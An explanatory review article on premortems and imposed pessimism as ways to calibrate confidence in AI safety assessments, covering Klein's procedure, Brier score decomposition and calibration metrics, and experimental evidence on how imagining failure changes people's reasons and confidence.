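# Do premortems and imposed pessimism improve the calibration of AI risk assessments?

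## What a premortem is and how calibration is measured

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has failed and write down why, before anyone carries it out. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for project teams, and consultants and public agencies now recommend it to counter overconfidence. It is one form of imposed pessimism, which means any rule or instruction that makes assessors assume failure, search for it or give it more weight, whatever they believe. People who judge whether an AI system is safe can also use premortems, but they often have to estimate a probability, and it is less obvious how assuming failure affects that estimate.

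Suppose a team at an AI company is 90% sure that a new model is safe to release. The team runs a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the model has caused serious harm six months later and writes down how it happened. Afterwards, the team lowers its estimate to 70%. Whether 70% is a better estimate depends on how often claims like this one turn out to be true, which the team can't learn from the premortem itself. If nine in ten such claims are true, the premortem made a good estimate worse. If only six in ten are true, 70% is still too high, but much closer than 90%.

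### Klein's procedure

The technique is older than the article that usually gets the credit. McDermott (2023) remembers a kickoff meeting some twenty years earlier at which Klein, who owned the company, described a future where the project had failed and asked the room for reasons. (McDermott was a new graduate and mostly recalls the pressure to say something insightful.) Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, later set the procedure out for a general business readership:

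1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone and in silence, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until it has a record of every reason.
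5. After the session the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

A premortem differs from an ordinary critique in that the leader asks what did go wrong, rather than what might. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as though it had already happened, and Klein presents the premortem as an application of it.

The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of the version in Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, gives more practical detail. The session takes about an hour, including three minutes of writing. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a complete and embarrassing disaster but not its cause. The team then addresses the two or three most worrying items, schedules a second meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months. Accounts differ on who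 should run the session. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company where the project leader ran it and spoke first, to show that candour was welcome. Koller and Lovallo, who also write for executives, would have somebody with no stake in the outcome run it, rather than the chief executive or the project's champion.

A premortem combines at least two ingredients: the assumption of failure, and a set of speaking rules (write alone first, then take turns) that lets a junior or worried person raise a problem without seeming disloyal. Klein emphasizes the speaking rules because he thinks one reason projects fail is that people with reservations keep quiet while the plan can still be changed. A team that silently wrote down its worries in the same way, but without assuming the project had failed, might get much of the benefit. Only an experiment that separates the two ingredients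 could show whether it would, and Collins remarks in *The premortem* that the experimental literature is thin.

### Other forms of imposed pessimism

The technique most similar to a premortem is considering the opposite, in which a person is asked to think about how their current belief could be wrong. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in social judgment occur because people don't do this unprompted. They tested the idea in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. The instruction is milder than Klein's because people don't have to accept that their belief is false.

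In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the plan regardless of what they think of it. The rest of the group can go on believing the plan will work, and they know the critic is playing a part.

Worst-case analysis changes the inputs to a calculation. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), which accompanies the British government's guidance on spending decisions, takes an invented public-service project and raises its equipment costs by 40% in every year. The project's net value to society falls from £582,000 to £432,000. The calculation shows how much would be lost in the bad case but assigns that case no probability.

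The bluntest form of imposed pessimism is a fixed adjustment, where the assessor adds a set percentage to the estimate. For an unusual civil engineering project with an initial cost of £100 million, HM Treasury's worked example adds 66%, for a total of £166 million. The adjustment then shrinks as the planners find specific risks and remove them. They identify a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million on preventing it, after which the adjustment drops from £66 million to £36 million. HM Treasury's earlier *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) tells appraisers to base such adjustments on data from past or similar projects, and to use generic percentages only where they have nothing better.

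That last rule matters when a team lowers its confidence from 90% to 70%. When someone fits an adjustment to past overruns, those overruns determine its size. But Klein's five steps don't specify how far confidence should fall, so a team that drops to 70% might as easily have dropped to 80% or 50% with different people in the room.

### Three kinds of AI assessment, and one meaning of "confidence"

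Assessors of AI systems record their judgements in several formats, of which three matter most here.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say the developer should state its confidence in each claim and presume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

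A red-team exercise is a test in which people or AI systems are told to make a system fail. It produces a list of the failures they found. Buhl and colleagues include a report from outside red-teamers among the evidence a safety case might cite.

A risk register is a list of possible harms, usually with a likelihood, severity, owner and planned response for each. Organisations update it throughout a project, so an entry can change many times before anyone learns whether the harm occurs.

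A safety case gives the probability that things are fine, while a risk register gives the probability that they are not, so "overconfident" can mean opposite mistakes in the two formats. From here on, confidence means the probability that a safety claim is true. A register entry that puts the chance of some harm at 30% is thus 70% confidence that the harm will not happen. Overconfidence in safety means giving safety claims higher probabilities than their record warrants, which understates the risk. Underconfidence in safety is the opposite error and overstates the risk.

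The same estimates can be overconfident or underconfident depending on how the claim is worded. A 2025 report by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, describes a study of nine physicians and more than 1,500 diagnoses. When the physicians were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia, they were right about 20% of the time. This is usually described as gross overconfidence, which is correct for the diagnosis. But it also means they gave 20% confidence to the claim "this patient does not have pneumonia", which was true about 80% of the time. Under the convention used here, they were badly underconfident in safety, and a premortem that made them more worried would have made their estimates worse.

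### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Claims that an assessor gives 80% should come true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Good calibration is possible. The Behavioural Insights Team contrasts the physicians with American weather forecasters, for whom it rained about 80% of the time when they gave an 80% chance of rain. The report attributes the difference to feedback. Forecasters learn within hours whether it rained, and do so thousands of times, while the physicians waited much longer to find out whether they were right.

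Discrimination, a separate skill from calibration, is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. An assessor who knows that 80% of past safety claims have held, and writes "80%" on every new one without reading it, is perfectly calibrated as long as the rate stays the same. But these estimates can't help anyone decide which model to hold back, because the dangerous model gets the same figure as the harmless ones.

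A forecaster can also be poorly calibrated but good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a worked example from the manual for the *brier* command in Stata, a statistics package, a local pundit forecasts a team's chances in twenty basketball games. The team won 65% of them, but the pundit's average forecast was 48%, which is 17 percentage points too low, although some of that gap could be luck with so few games. Yet if one win and one loss were picked at random, there was nearly a nine in ten chance that the pundit had given the win the higher forecast. Someone who raised all the forecasts to correct for the pundit's pessimism would have had a very good guide to the results.

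Neither is a property of a single estimate. If the team says 70%, releases the model and nothing bad happens, the outcome is consistent with 70%, 90% and 99%. Measuring calibration requires a set of claims with known outcomes, which is impossible to get for some safety claims. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No feasible number of releases could show whether developers who are 95% certain that a model's risk is below that threshold are right 95% of the time. Claims such as "outside testers will not get past this safeguard within a month" can be checked quickly and could build up a record, but good calibration on them is only indirect evidence of good calibration on claims about catastrophic risk.

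### The Brier score

The standard way to put calibration and discrimination on one scale is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. For N claims, with p for the confidence in a claim and y equal to 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed,

B = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and zero means the forecaster was completely certain and right every time. If the model in the opening example turns out safe, the team scores 0.01 for having said 90% and 0.09 for having said 70%. If it turns out unsafe, the scores are 0.81 and 0.49. Moving from 90% to 70% after the premortem therefore raises the score by 0.08 when the claim holds and lowers it by 0.32 when it fails. The average scores are equal when 80% of such claims hold, so 70% is the better forecast below that rate and 90% is better above it.

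The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Put all claims with the same stated confidence into a group. Let P be the confidence in a group, n the number of claims in it and f the share of them that held, and let b be the base rate, the share of all N claims that held. Then

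B = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

where

- miscalibration = Σ (n/N)(f − P)², summing over the groups
- resolution = Σ (n/N)(f − b)², summing over the groups
- outcome uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is zero when every stated figure matches its observed frequency. Resolution is the measure of discrimination, and it is zero when claims hold equally often whatever confidence the assessor gave them. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. It is the score of someone who always states the base rate, as Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out, so it serves as the mark to beat. (Merkle and Hartman add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.)

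Siegert's derivation also shows that the miscalibration term equals the amount by which the Brier score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency at which claims given that probability turned out to be true. Anyone with a good record of past claims can therefore remove this part of the error with a lookup table, without thinking further about the case at hand. Adjusting probabilities this way, using a formula fitted to past outcomes, is called recalibration. It cannot improve discrimination, which requires information about which claims are weak.

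Two further measures are common in work on AI models. Expected calibration error uses the same gaps as the miscalibration term but doesn't square them. The analyst sorts the estimates into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), finds the absolute difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of claims that proved true, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of estimates in its bin. A value of 0.10 means that stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

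AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that held had higher confidence than a randomly chosen claim that failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The basketball pundit scored 0.88. Only the order of the estimates affects it, so an assessor can lower every estimate by the same amount without changing AUROC.

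The table shows these calculations for 100 invented safety claims, 80 of which hold. Outcome uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in every row.

| Confidence stated | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 claims | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all 100 claims | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80% for all 100 claims (the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 |
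| 90% for 50 claims, of which 45 hold; 70% for 50 claims, of which 35 hold | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.66 |
| The same two groups, at 70% and 50% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

If a premortem moves an assessor from the first row to the second, overconfidence is replaced by an equal amount of underconfidence, and every measure in the table stays the same. The assessor in the fourth row gives 90% to the stronger claims and 70% to the weaker ones, which scores better than giving every claim the base rate. In the last row, the same assessor has lowered every estimate by another 20 percentage points. The estimates still separate stronger claims from weaker ones as well as before, but the Brier score is now worse than that of an assessor who gives the base rate without reading the claims. The effect of a premortem on these scores therefore depends largely on whether it lowers confidence in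 every claim or mainly in the claims that go on to fail.

These measures have weaknesses that matter for AI. Merkle and Hartman note that the usual split of the Brier score suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as daily rain, and that a base rate means much less when the questions cover unrelated topics. A pool of safety claims about cyberattacks, biological weapons and biased hiring tools would have that problem. The results also depend on how the analyst groups the estimates, and Siegert warns that the observed frequencies become unreliable when there are nearly as many groups as claims. The base rate can also be too easy to beat. When Siegert compared forecasts of European summer temperatures with a simple projection from the previous summer instead of the long-run average, the forecasts' advantage on a related score for temperatures shrank by almost half. An AI assessor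 who beats the base rate might likewise do no better than someone who assumes that each new model will behave like the last one.

### A better plan and a better probability

People who recommend premortems usually say that they both improve plans and reduce overconfidence. McKinsey Quarterly reports that the technology company ended up with a stronger plan, and adds that premortems reduce overconfidence more than other methods of critique. The National Weather Service lists improved plans among the uses of the exercise and says that Klein finds it helps prevent overconfidence. Klein's article is mostly about the plan, but it also says that the exercise tempers the "damn-the-torpedoes attitude" of people who are overinvested in a project. Koller and Lovallo describe a narrower use, in which a team holds a premortem after deciding to go ahead, to reduce the risks rather than reconsider the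 decision.

Klein's best story about premortems involves a team preparing to give military air-campaign planners some advanced algorithms. During the premortem, a member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run when people needed quick answers. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team added the shortcut, and the project succeeded. The premortem improved the plan, but the story has no bearing on calibration, because nobody in it states a probability and one success could not have tested calibration anyway.

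A premortem can make a model safer without improving the team's estimate of its safety, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the AI team's premortem turns up a way around one of the model's safeguards, and the engineers close it. The model is now safer than it was when the team said 90%, so if 90% was fair then, the right figure is now higher. If the team is still shaken by the session and stays at 70%, its estimate has become worse even though the model has improved. Alternatively, the team may find nothing it can fix but still move from 90% to a figure that fits its track record. Its estimate is then better, but the model is as dangerous as before.

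Klein's fifth step revises the plan, so confidence stated after it concerns a different plan from confidence stated before the session or after the list-making. HM Treasury's method accounts for such changes by reducing the pessimistic adjustment as planners remove risks. A premortem includes no similar step unless the team adds one. To test whether premortems improve calibration, a researcher would need stated probabilities for many claims, from people who did a premortem and from comparable people who did not, along with the outcomes and a record of which version of the plan each probability refers to.

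## How assuming failure changes the reasons people give

In a premortem, people list reasons for failure before anyone revises a probability, and the best-known statistic about the technique concerns how many reasons people give. It comes from a 1989 paper on how people explain events, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. That paper is the only research Klein cites in his article. According to Collins's summary, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

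Those two instructions differ in tense and in certainty. "The project has failed" puts the failure in the past and makes it certain. Tense and certainty usually go together, but an experimenter can vary them separately. "The project is certain to fail next year" describes a certain failure in the future, while "the project may have failed last week, and we haven't heard" describes an uncertain one in the past. If tense changes the reasons people give, the facilitator needs to ask them to imagine looking back from the future, but if certainty does, the facilitator could simply announce that failure is guaranteed. Collins's summary attributes the effect mainly to certainty.

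### How the 30% figure changed

Klein reported the finding differently, saying that prospective hindsight raises the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out the discrepancy, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to use the list as evidence.

Suppose an AI team asks what might go wrong with its model and lists ten reasons, four of which are real weaknesses. A premortem raises the total to thirteen. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the team has 30% more reasons but no more correct ones, and the correct share has fallen from 40% to 31%. Klein's version would follow only if the extra reasons were correct as often as the others, which can't be determined by counting them.

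Other sources depart further from the 1989 result. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but keeps the 30% gain in ability. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, tells its project teams in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* that studies found an improvement of "up to 30%" in identifying risks. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, describes the gain as greater accuracy in identifying future outcomes. That is a claim about forecasting, which is what a team estimating AI risk would most like to have, but the 1989 result was a count of reasons and doesn't support it.

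### Are the extra reasons any good?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) did assess quality. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes for the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

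A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change to the plan for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both scales. The premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan.

The researchers had based the scenario on a real project, so the panel could also check the lists for "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic problems that the original project had missed. The premortem teams did better on this measure too. This is the experiment's most valuable result because it compares people's reasons with something that actually went wrong, rather than with a panel's sense of what is plausible.

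The study still covers only one torpedo. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, so each technique had only about ten independent attempts. A team that lists more risks is also more likely to include a historical surprise, even if it is no better at picking risks. In Gallop's dissertation on the same study, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the premortem came out ahead in three of the hypothesis tests, presumably not in all of them.

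Brainstorming may also be a weak comparison. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, cite a meta-analysis which found that brainstorming groups produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone. If Gallop's premortem teams wrote in silence before they spoke, as Klein recommends, that step could explain some of their lead.

Records from working projects are larger but have no control group. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, which identified 1,232 risks in total. The average session took about three hours and produced 32 risks (range 11 to 60). Of 425 risks that projects carried into their risk registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest came from later activity-by-activity reviews.

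EFCOG concludes that premortems are far more efficient than other techniques. But the premortem always went first, when the obvious risks had yet to be listed, and another kind of review might also have found three quarters of the risks if it had gone first. The severity grades are more informative because they compare the kinds of risks each review found. About 19% of the premortem risks were in the two most serious categories, and EFCOG judged the mix from the later reviews to be essentially the same, so the risks the premortems missed were about as serious as the ones they found.

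In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe designing a service that would lend tablets through libraries so that people with little computer experience could get video tutoring. Their team of six held two premortems in about an hour and a half and listed 30 failures. Some were technical, such as a dropped connection or a dead battery. Others involved people, such as a librarian making the device sound difficult or a borrower crushing it by returning it through the book drop. The team also proposed 33 solutions and judged 15 of them new to every member. Bettin and colleagues found the exercise useful but warn that it doesn't guarantee a complete list, and that in high-hazard work it should only supplement more deliberate methods.

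### Premortems and worst-case analysis

Brainstorming doesn't require pessimism, so comparing it with a premortem can't show whether assuming failure has an effect beyond that of pessimism. Researchers at Michigan Technological University came closer to testing this in three experiments, two of which compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise.

In the other study, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six outdoor exercises under time pressure. They used a premortem for half of the exercises and the standard military method of evaluating a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less prone to getting stuck on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. *Premortem light* (2016), an earlier report on 48 cadets, also found that plans were better with the premortem. This is good evidence that a quick premortem can improve what a team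 does, but we learn little from it about the reasons the cadets thought of, and nothing about how likely they thought they were to succeed.

In a comparison of premortems with worst-case analysis, 72 people from university organisations individually evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods didn't differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, although producing more reasons is supposed to be a main benefit of premortems. The researchers then gave 82 people a complex and unfamiliar plan, which some evaluated alone and others in face-to-face groups. This time the premortem produced more reasons. Groups also came up with more solutions than individuals.

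Perhaps people who know a plan well can easily name its weaknesses under either instruction, and the premortem helps mainly when people have to search for them. This is a guess, because the setting changed along with the plan. A null result from 72 people is also compatible with a modest real difference. Either way, a team can't count on a 30% improvement whenever it replaces another critical exercise with a premortem.

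In both experiments, the researchers sorted the reasons into categories and found that the premortem and the worst-case exercise produced different mixes, even when the total number of reasons did not differ. They took this as a sign that the two methods lead people to approach a plan differently. Bettin and colleagues cite Peabody and Veinott's 2017 comparison, along with an earlier experiment, as evidence that premortems lead to more actionable ideas than other ways of evaluating a plan. Because the premortem and the worst-case exercise can produce different kinds of reasons, a team with time for two sessions may learn more by using both than by repeating one.

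### Certainty and permission

One explanation for the longer lists is that people feel more need to explain an event they take as certain. Someone told that a release might go wrong can reply "probably not" and stop thinking, but that reply doesn't work if they are told it has already gone wrong. Bettin and colleagues similarly say that the premise saves groups from spending the session arguing over how likely failure is. *Uncertainty Salience and Episodic Future Thinking* provides some indirect support. In its experiment, people who were made to feel uncertain could think of fewer future events than a control group, though the task was about events in general, not causes of a failure.

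The other explanation is that the premise, like Klein's speaking rules, gives people permission to dissent. Once the boss has announced that the plan failed, naming a flaw is part of doing the exercise well. EFCOG's instructions rely heavily on this. The facilitator describes a failure so humiliating that former teammates avoid eye contact in the street, which is meant to let people be critical without feeling guilty. EFCOG also advises holding the session early, before raising a risk can sound like criticism of somebody's work.

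Klein's anecdotes fit both explanations. In one, a senior executive suggested that a research project had "failed" because there was too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The executive may have already known about the problem and kept quiet, or may have thought of it only when asked to explain the failure.

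An experimenter could separate the effect of certainty from the effect of permission by having people write alone and anonymously, so that they have nobody to offend. If assuming failure still lengthened their lists, permission could not be the reason. If it lengthened lists only in groups, and especially with a manager present, permission would be the better explanation. The torpedo and cadet experiments can't settle this because their premortem teams were given both.

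The 1989 result fits the certainty explanation better, since explaining events in general doesn't require anyone to criticise a colleague's plan. So does the experiment with 82 people, where both exercises invited criticism but only the premortem treated the failure as a fact. The experiment with 72 people had the same contrast but found no difference in numbers. The larger experiment could in principle also test the permission explanation, because it included both groups and individuals. If permission matters, the premortem's lead should be bigger in groups than among people working alone. The findings that premortems produced more reasons overall and groups produced more solutions don't show whether it was.

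Keysor and colleagues studied the same problem by measuring confidence. They showed 53 students a university's plan for handling a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task as a control group. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group in their confidence. Since imagined success is just as certain as imagined failure, certainty alone is not enough to lower confidence, even if it leads people to list more reasons.

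In their second experiment, 43 students did premortems either alone or with group discussion, and confidence changed by a similar amount in both conditions. (The F and p values on their poster don't match, though neither would be significant.) This is slight evidence against permission to voice doubts being the main cause. But the students were judging a password policy that none of them wrote, so they had little to fear from speaking up and permission would have made little difference. An engineer who doubts the safety of a model that the company is about to launch may have more to fear.

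### From reasons to probabilities

If a premortem works partly by stopping people from arguing about likelihood, the list it produces won't show how likely each risk is. The leader also tells every team that its plan has failed, even if the plan is excellent. At Savannah River, even the shortest list had 11 risks. An AI team that lists 20 ways its model could cause harm has learned very little from the number 20, and a long list may lead people to overestimate the total risk.

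A premortem's list of reasons for failure is evidence about the probability of failure only if premortems tend to produce different lists for unsafe systems than for safe ones. Suppose a team has 90% confidence in each of 1,000 safety claims, and 900 of them hold. Suppose also that a premortem finds a specific way around a safeguard for 60% of the claims that fail and 20% of those that hold, and that nobody repairs it before release. The team will find such a flaw for 60 failing claims and 180 sound ones, so its confidence in a claim after finding one should fall to 180 out of 240, or 75%. If it finds none, its confidence should rise to about 95%, because 720 of the remaining 760 claims hold. If premortems found such flaws equally often for both kinds of claim, confidence should stay at 90% whatever the team found.

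The result of that calculation depends entirely on the invented rates of 60% and 20%. Gallop's experiment comes closest to testing whether premortem lists contain real problems, but it can't supply such rates because every team assessed the same torpedo. It could show which technique found more of that project's surprises, but not whether the lists for doomed projects differ from the lists for sound ones.

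The quality of the reasons matters more than their number, mainly because a team can check a specific reason. If someone suggests that the testers only tried attacks in English, the team can investigate that in an afternoon and should then raise or lower its confidence. Klein mentions an executive who explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project by saying that interest had waned after the CEO retired. That could happen to almost any project, and people explaining an imagined failure often blame outside causes like this.

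When the assessor is a language model, the reasons it lists may have little to do with the probability it gives. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used several differently worded prompts to ask models which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on. They then ran the forecasts many times and extracted the questions on which the answers diverged. For 59 college basketball games, the models predicted these disagreements from the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. In a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about free throws, but one thing they differed over was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

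The two sets of questions overlapped less than they did when Reber and colleagues shuffled the labels showing which set each question came from. Predicting points of disagreement is a different task from explaining an imagined failure, and the models were much weaker than the best now available. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's list of possible failures explains how it reached its estimate. A reviewer who rules out every item on the list may still not have addressed what produced the estimate.

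## How explaining a failure lowers confidence

People who explain an imagined failure lose more confidence in the plan than people who only list its drawbacks. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. According to Collins, a premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing the pros and cons, or the cons alone.

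The cons-only group is the most useful comparison because those students also looked for faults in the plan, but without assuming it had failed. If looking for faults were all that mattered, the two groups should have lost about the same amount of confidence. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's larger effect to treating the failure as certain while focusing on the reasons for it.

In Veinott's later experiment with Keysor and Wojtyna, on the university's password plan, students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the exercise. Keysor and colleagues report a large effect, 0.81 standard deviations, but each group had only about 18 students, so the true effect could be much smaller. The students also rated how well they understood the plan. Those ratings followed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If the pattern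 is real, some students may have lost confidence because they noticed that they understood the plan less well than they had thought. That would be a better reason to lower an estimate than having just pictured a disaster.

### Confidence after the fixes

Veinott and colleagues also asked the students for solutions to the problems. Confidence rose again after the students proposed some, and it rose most in the premortem group, perhaps partly because that group had the most confidence to regain. The measured effect of a premortem therefore depends on whether researchers ask about confidence before or after people propose solutions.

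Suppose the AI team that went from 90% to 70% then agrees on a list of fixes and moves up to 85%. Its estimated chance of failure has fallen from 30% to 15%, so it is in effect assuming that the fixes halve the risk. That could be correct if the team is sure to make the fixes. But if there is only an even chance that it will make them, 85% is justified only if the fixes would remove the risk completely.

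The students' solutions changed nothing about the lockdown plan unless someone adopted them, so the rebound shows that thinking of a solution is itself reassuring. Working teams don't always adopt their solutions either. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people in total) early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of their main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most teams had solutions to such problems, but surprisingly few scaled back their designs when they revised their plans.

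An assessor who records confidence only after the mitigations will have trouble interpreting the figure. A move from 90% to 85% could suggest that the premortem had little effect, when confidence may have dropped sharply and then made a large, possibly unjustified recovery. Recording one estimate for the unchanged system after listing the possible failures, and another after engineers have made and tested the fixes, would be more informative. If the safety case needs an estimate between those two points, the assessor can make it conditional on specific repairs.

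### Imagined failure and imagined success

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports the largest set of experiments, which included a pilot and three preregistered studies with 2,345 people in total. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. In the main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made predictions about fantasy football and 615 set themselves health goals. Everyone except the health group could earn money for a good outcome.

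Participants first made their prediction or set their goal. The premortem group then imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Gandhi and colleagues compared this group with people who imagined a good outcome (a "preparade") and with a neutral group. The neutral group either imagined an outcome that the instructions didn't describe as good or bad (a "preflection") or did no exercise.

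Confidence was lower after the premortem, most clearly in comparison with the preparade. That comparison can exaggerate how much a premortem lowers ordinary confidence, because imagining success may have raised the preparade group's confidence. For example, if people average 7 out of 10 when left alone, 6.5 after a premortem and 8 after a preparade, the premortem accounts for only a third of the 1.5-point gap. The group that did nothing is the right baseline for a team deciding whether to hold a premortem. The preflection group's exercise was neutral about the outcome, but its members still imagined and explained one.

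The premortem also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and fewer on their own skill or effort. Some of these explanations may have been reasonable, since nobody predicting a basketball game can affect the score. But the difference was again clearest in comparison with people who had imagined success, which suggests that people blamed luck for failure more readily than they credited it for success.

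An AI team could blame its imagined disaster on a reckless customer or an unlucky coincidence. Its confidence might then fall even though nobody had looked harder at the team's own tests. Almost any model could be used by a reckless customer, so this kind of reason tends to produce a uniform shift, which lowers confidence equally in true and false claims.

The premortem also didn't make people do more to improve their results, such as researching or updating their prediction. That counts against the idea that lower confidence automatically makes people more careful, although these were individuals recruited online, with no project manager to follow up on their lists. In the three main studies, people reported their confidence after this chance to improve their results. Unlike Veinott's students, they hadn't gone through a stage of proposing solutions, which may be why the premortem's effect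 was still visible.

None of these premortem experiments shows whether the lower confidence was more accurate. The students evaluated the lockdown and password plans without seeing anyone carry them out. The basketball games and anagrams did have results, but Gandhi and colleagues report that confidence fell and don't compare it with performance.

### Why confidence can fall without new evidence

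A premortem can lower confidence even if it turns up nothing new, because explaining a hypothetical outcome makes it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), which reports three experiments on this effect, traces it to a 1977 study by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it. Other researchers found the same effect with elections, sporting events and people's own future performance.

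Hirt and Markman's first experiment shows how much explaining a claim can change people's estimates when they all have the same evidence. They gave 307 students the files of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each file included four answers to a test of risk preference, two risky and two cautious, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated the correlation at 0.65. Those who explained the reverse estimated −0.17, and a control group that did maths problems estimated 0.32. Explaining can't have made both groups more accurate, since it moved their estimates in opposite directions.

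Psychologists have two similar accounts of why this happens. One is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of reasons for it, and reasons they have just written down come to mind easily. The other, from Derek Koehler, is that explaining an outcome requires people to treat it as true temporarily, and while they do, they look for evidence that fits it and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. A premortem encourages both processes because it asks people to assume that a plan has failed and list reasons why.

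The drop in confidence is sometimes justified, because a premortem reminds some people of a real flaw they had been ignoring. A premortem may also correct overconfidence among the people who wrote the plan. They have spent weeks explaining to themselves how it will succeed, which may have inflated their confidence just as explaining a failure lowers it. If so, a premortem should bring their estimates back towards neutral, but push those of outside reviewers, who never explained the plan's success, below neutral. Keysor's students were outsiders in this sense, and their confidence fell further than the control group's. No experiment has tested the idea directly by comparing authors with outsiders.

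Hirt and Markman found that the effect largely disappears when people explain more than one outcome. Firefighter estimates from students who had explained two different relationships were between 0.26 and 0.33, about the same as in the control group. Hirt and Markman then tried the method on a real forecast. In May and June 1993, they gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in one division and asked them for the probability that the Montreal Expos would finish first. They also asked the fans to rate their confidence in their Montreal predictions on a scale that went up to 13.

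| Outcome the fans explained | Average chance given to Montreal | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 8.1 |
| Montreal wins | 69% | 9.5 |
| Montreal wins, then St. Louis wins | 45% | 7.8 |
| Montreal wins, then Chicago wins | 51% | 8.0 |
| Montreal wins, then a team of their choice wins | 45% | 7.5 |
| Montreal wins, then Florida wins | 64% | 9.2 |

Florida was a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last. Explaining how it could win barely lowered the estimate for Montreal, so an alternative has to be plausible before explaining it reduces confidence. The result also makes it unlikely that people were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the request to explain a Florida win was worded like the others.

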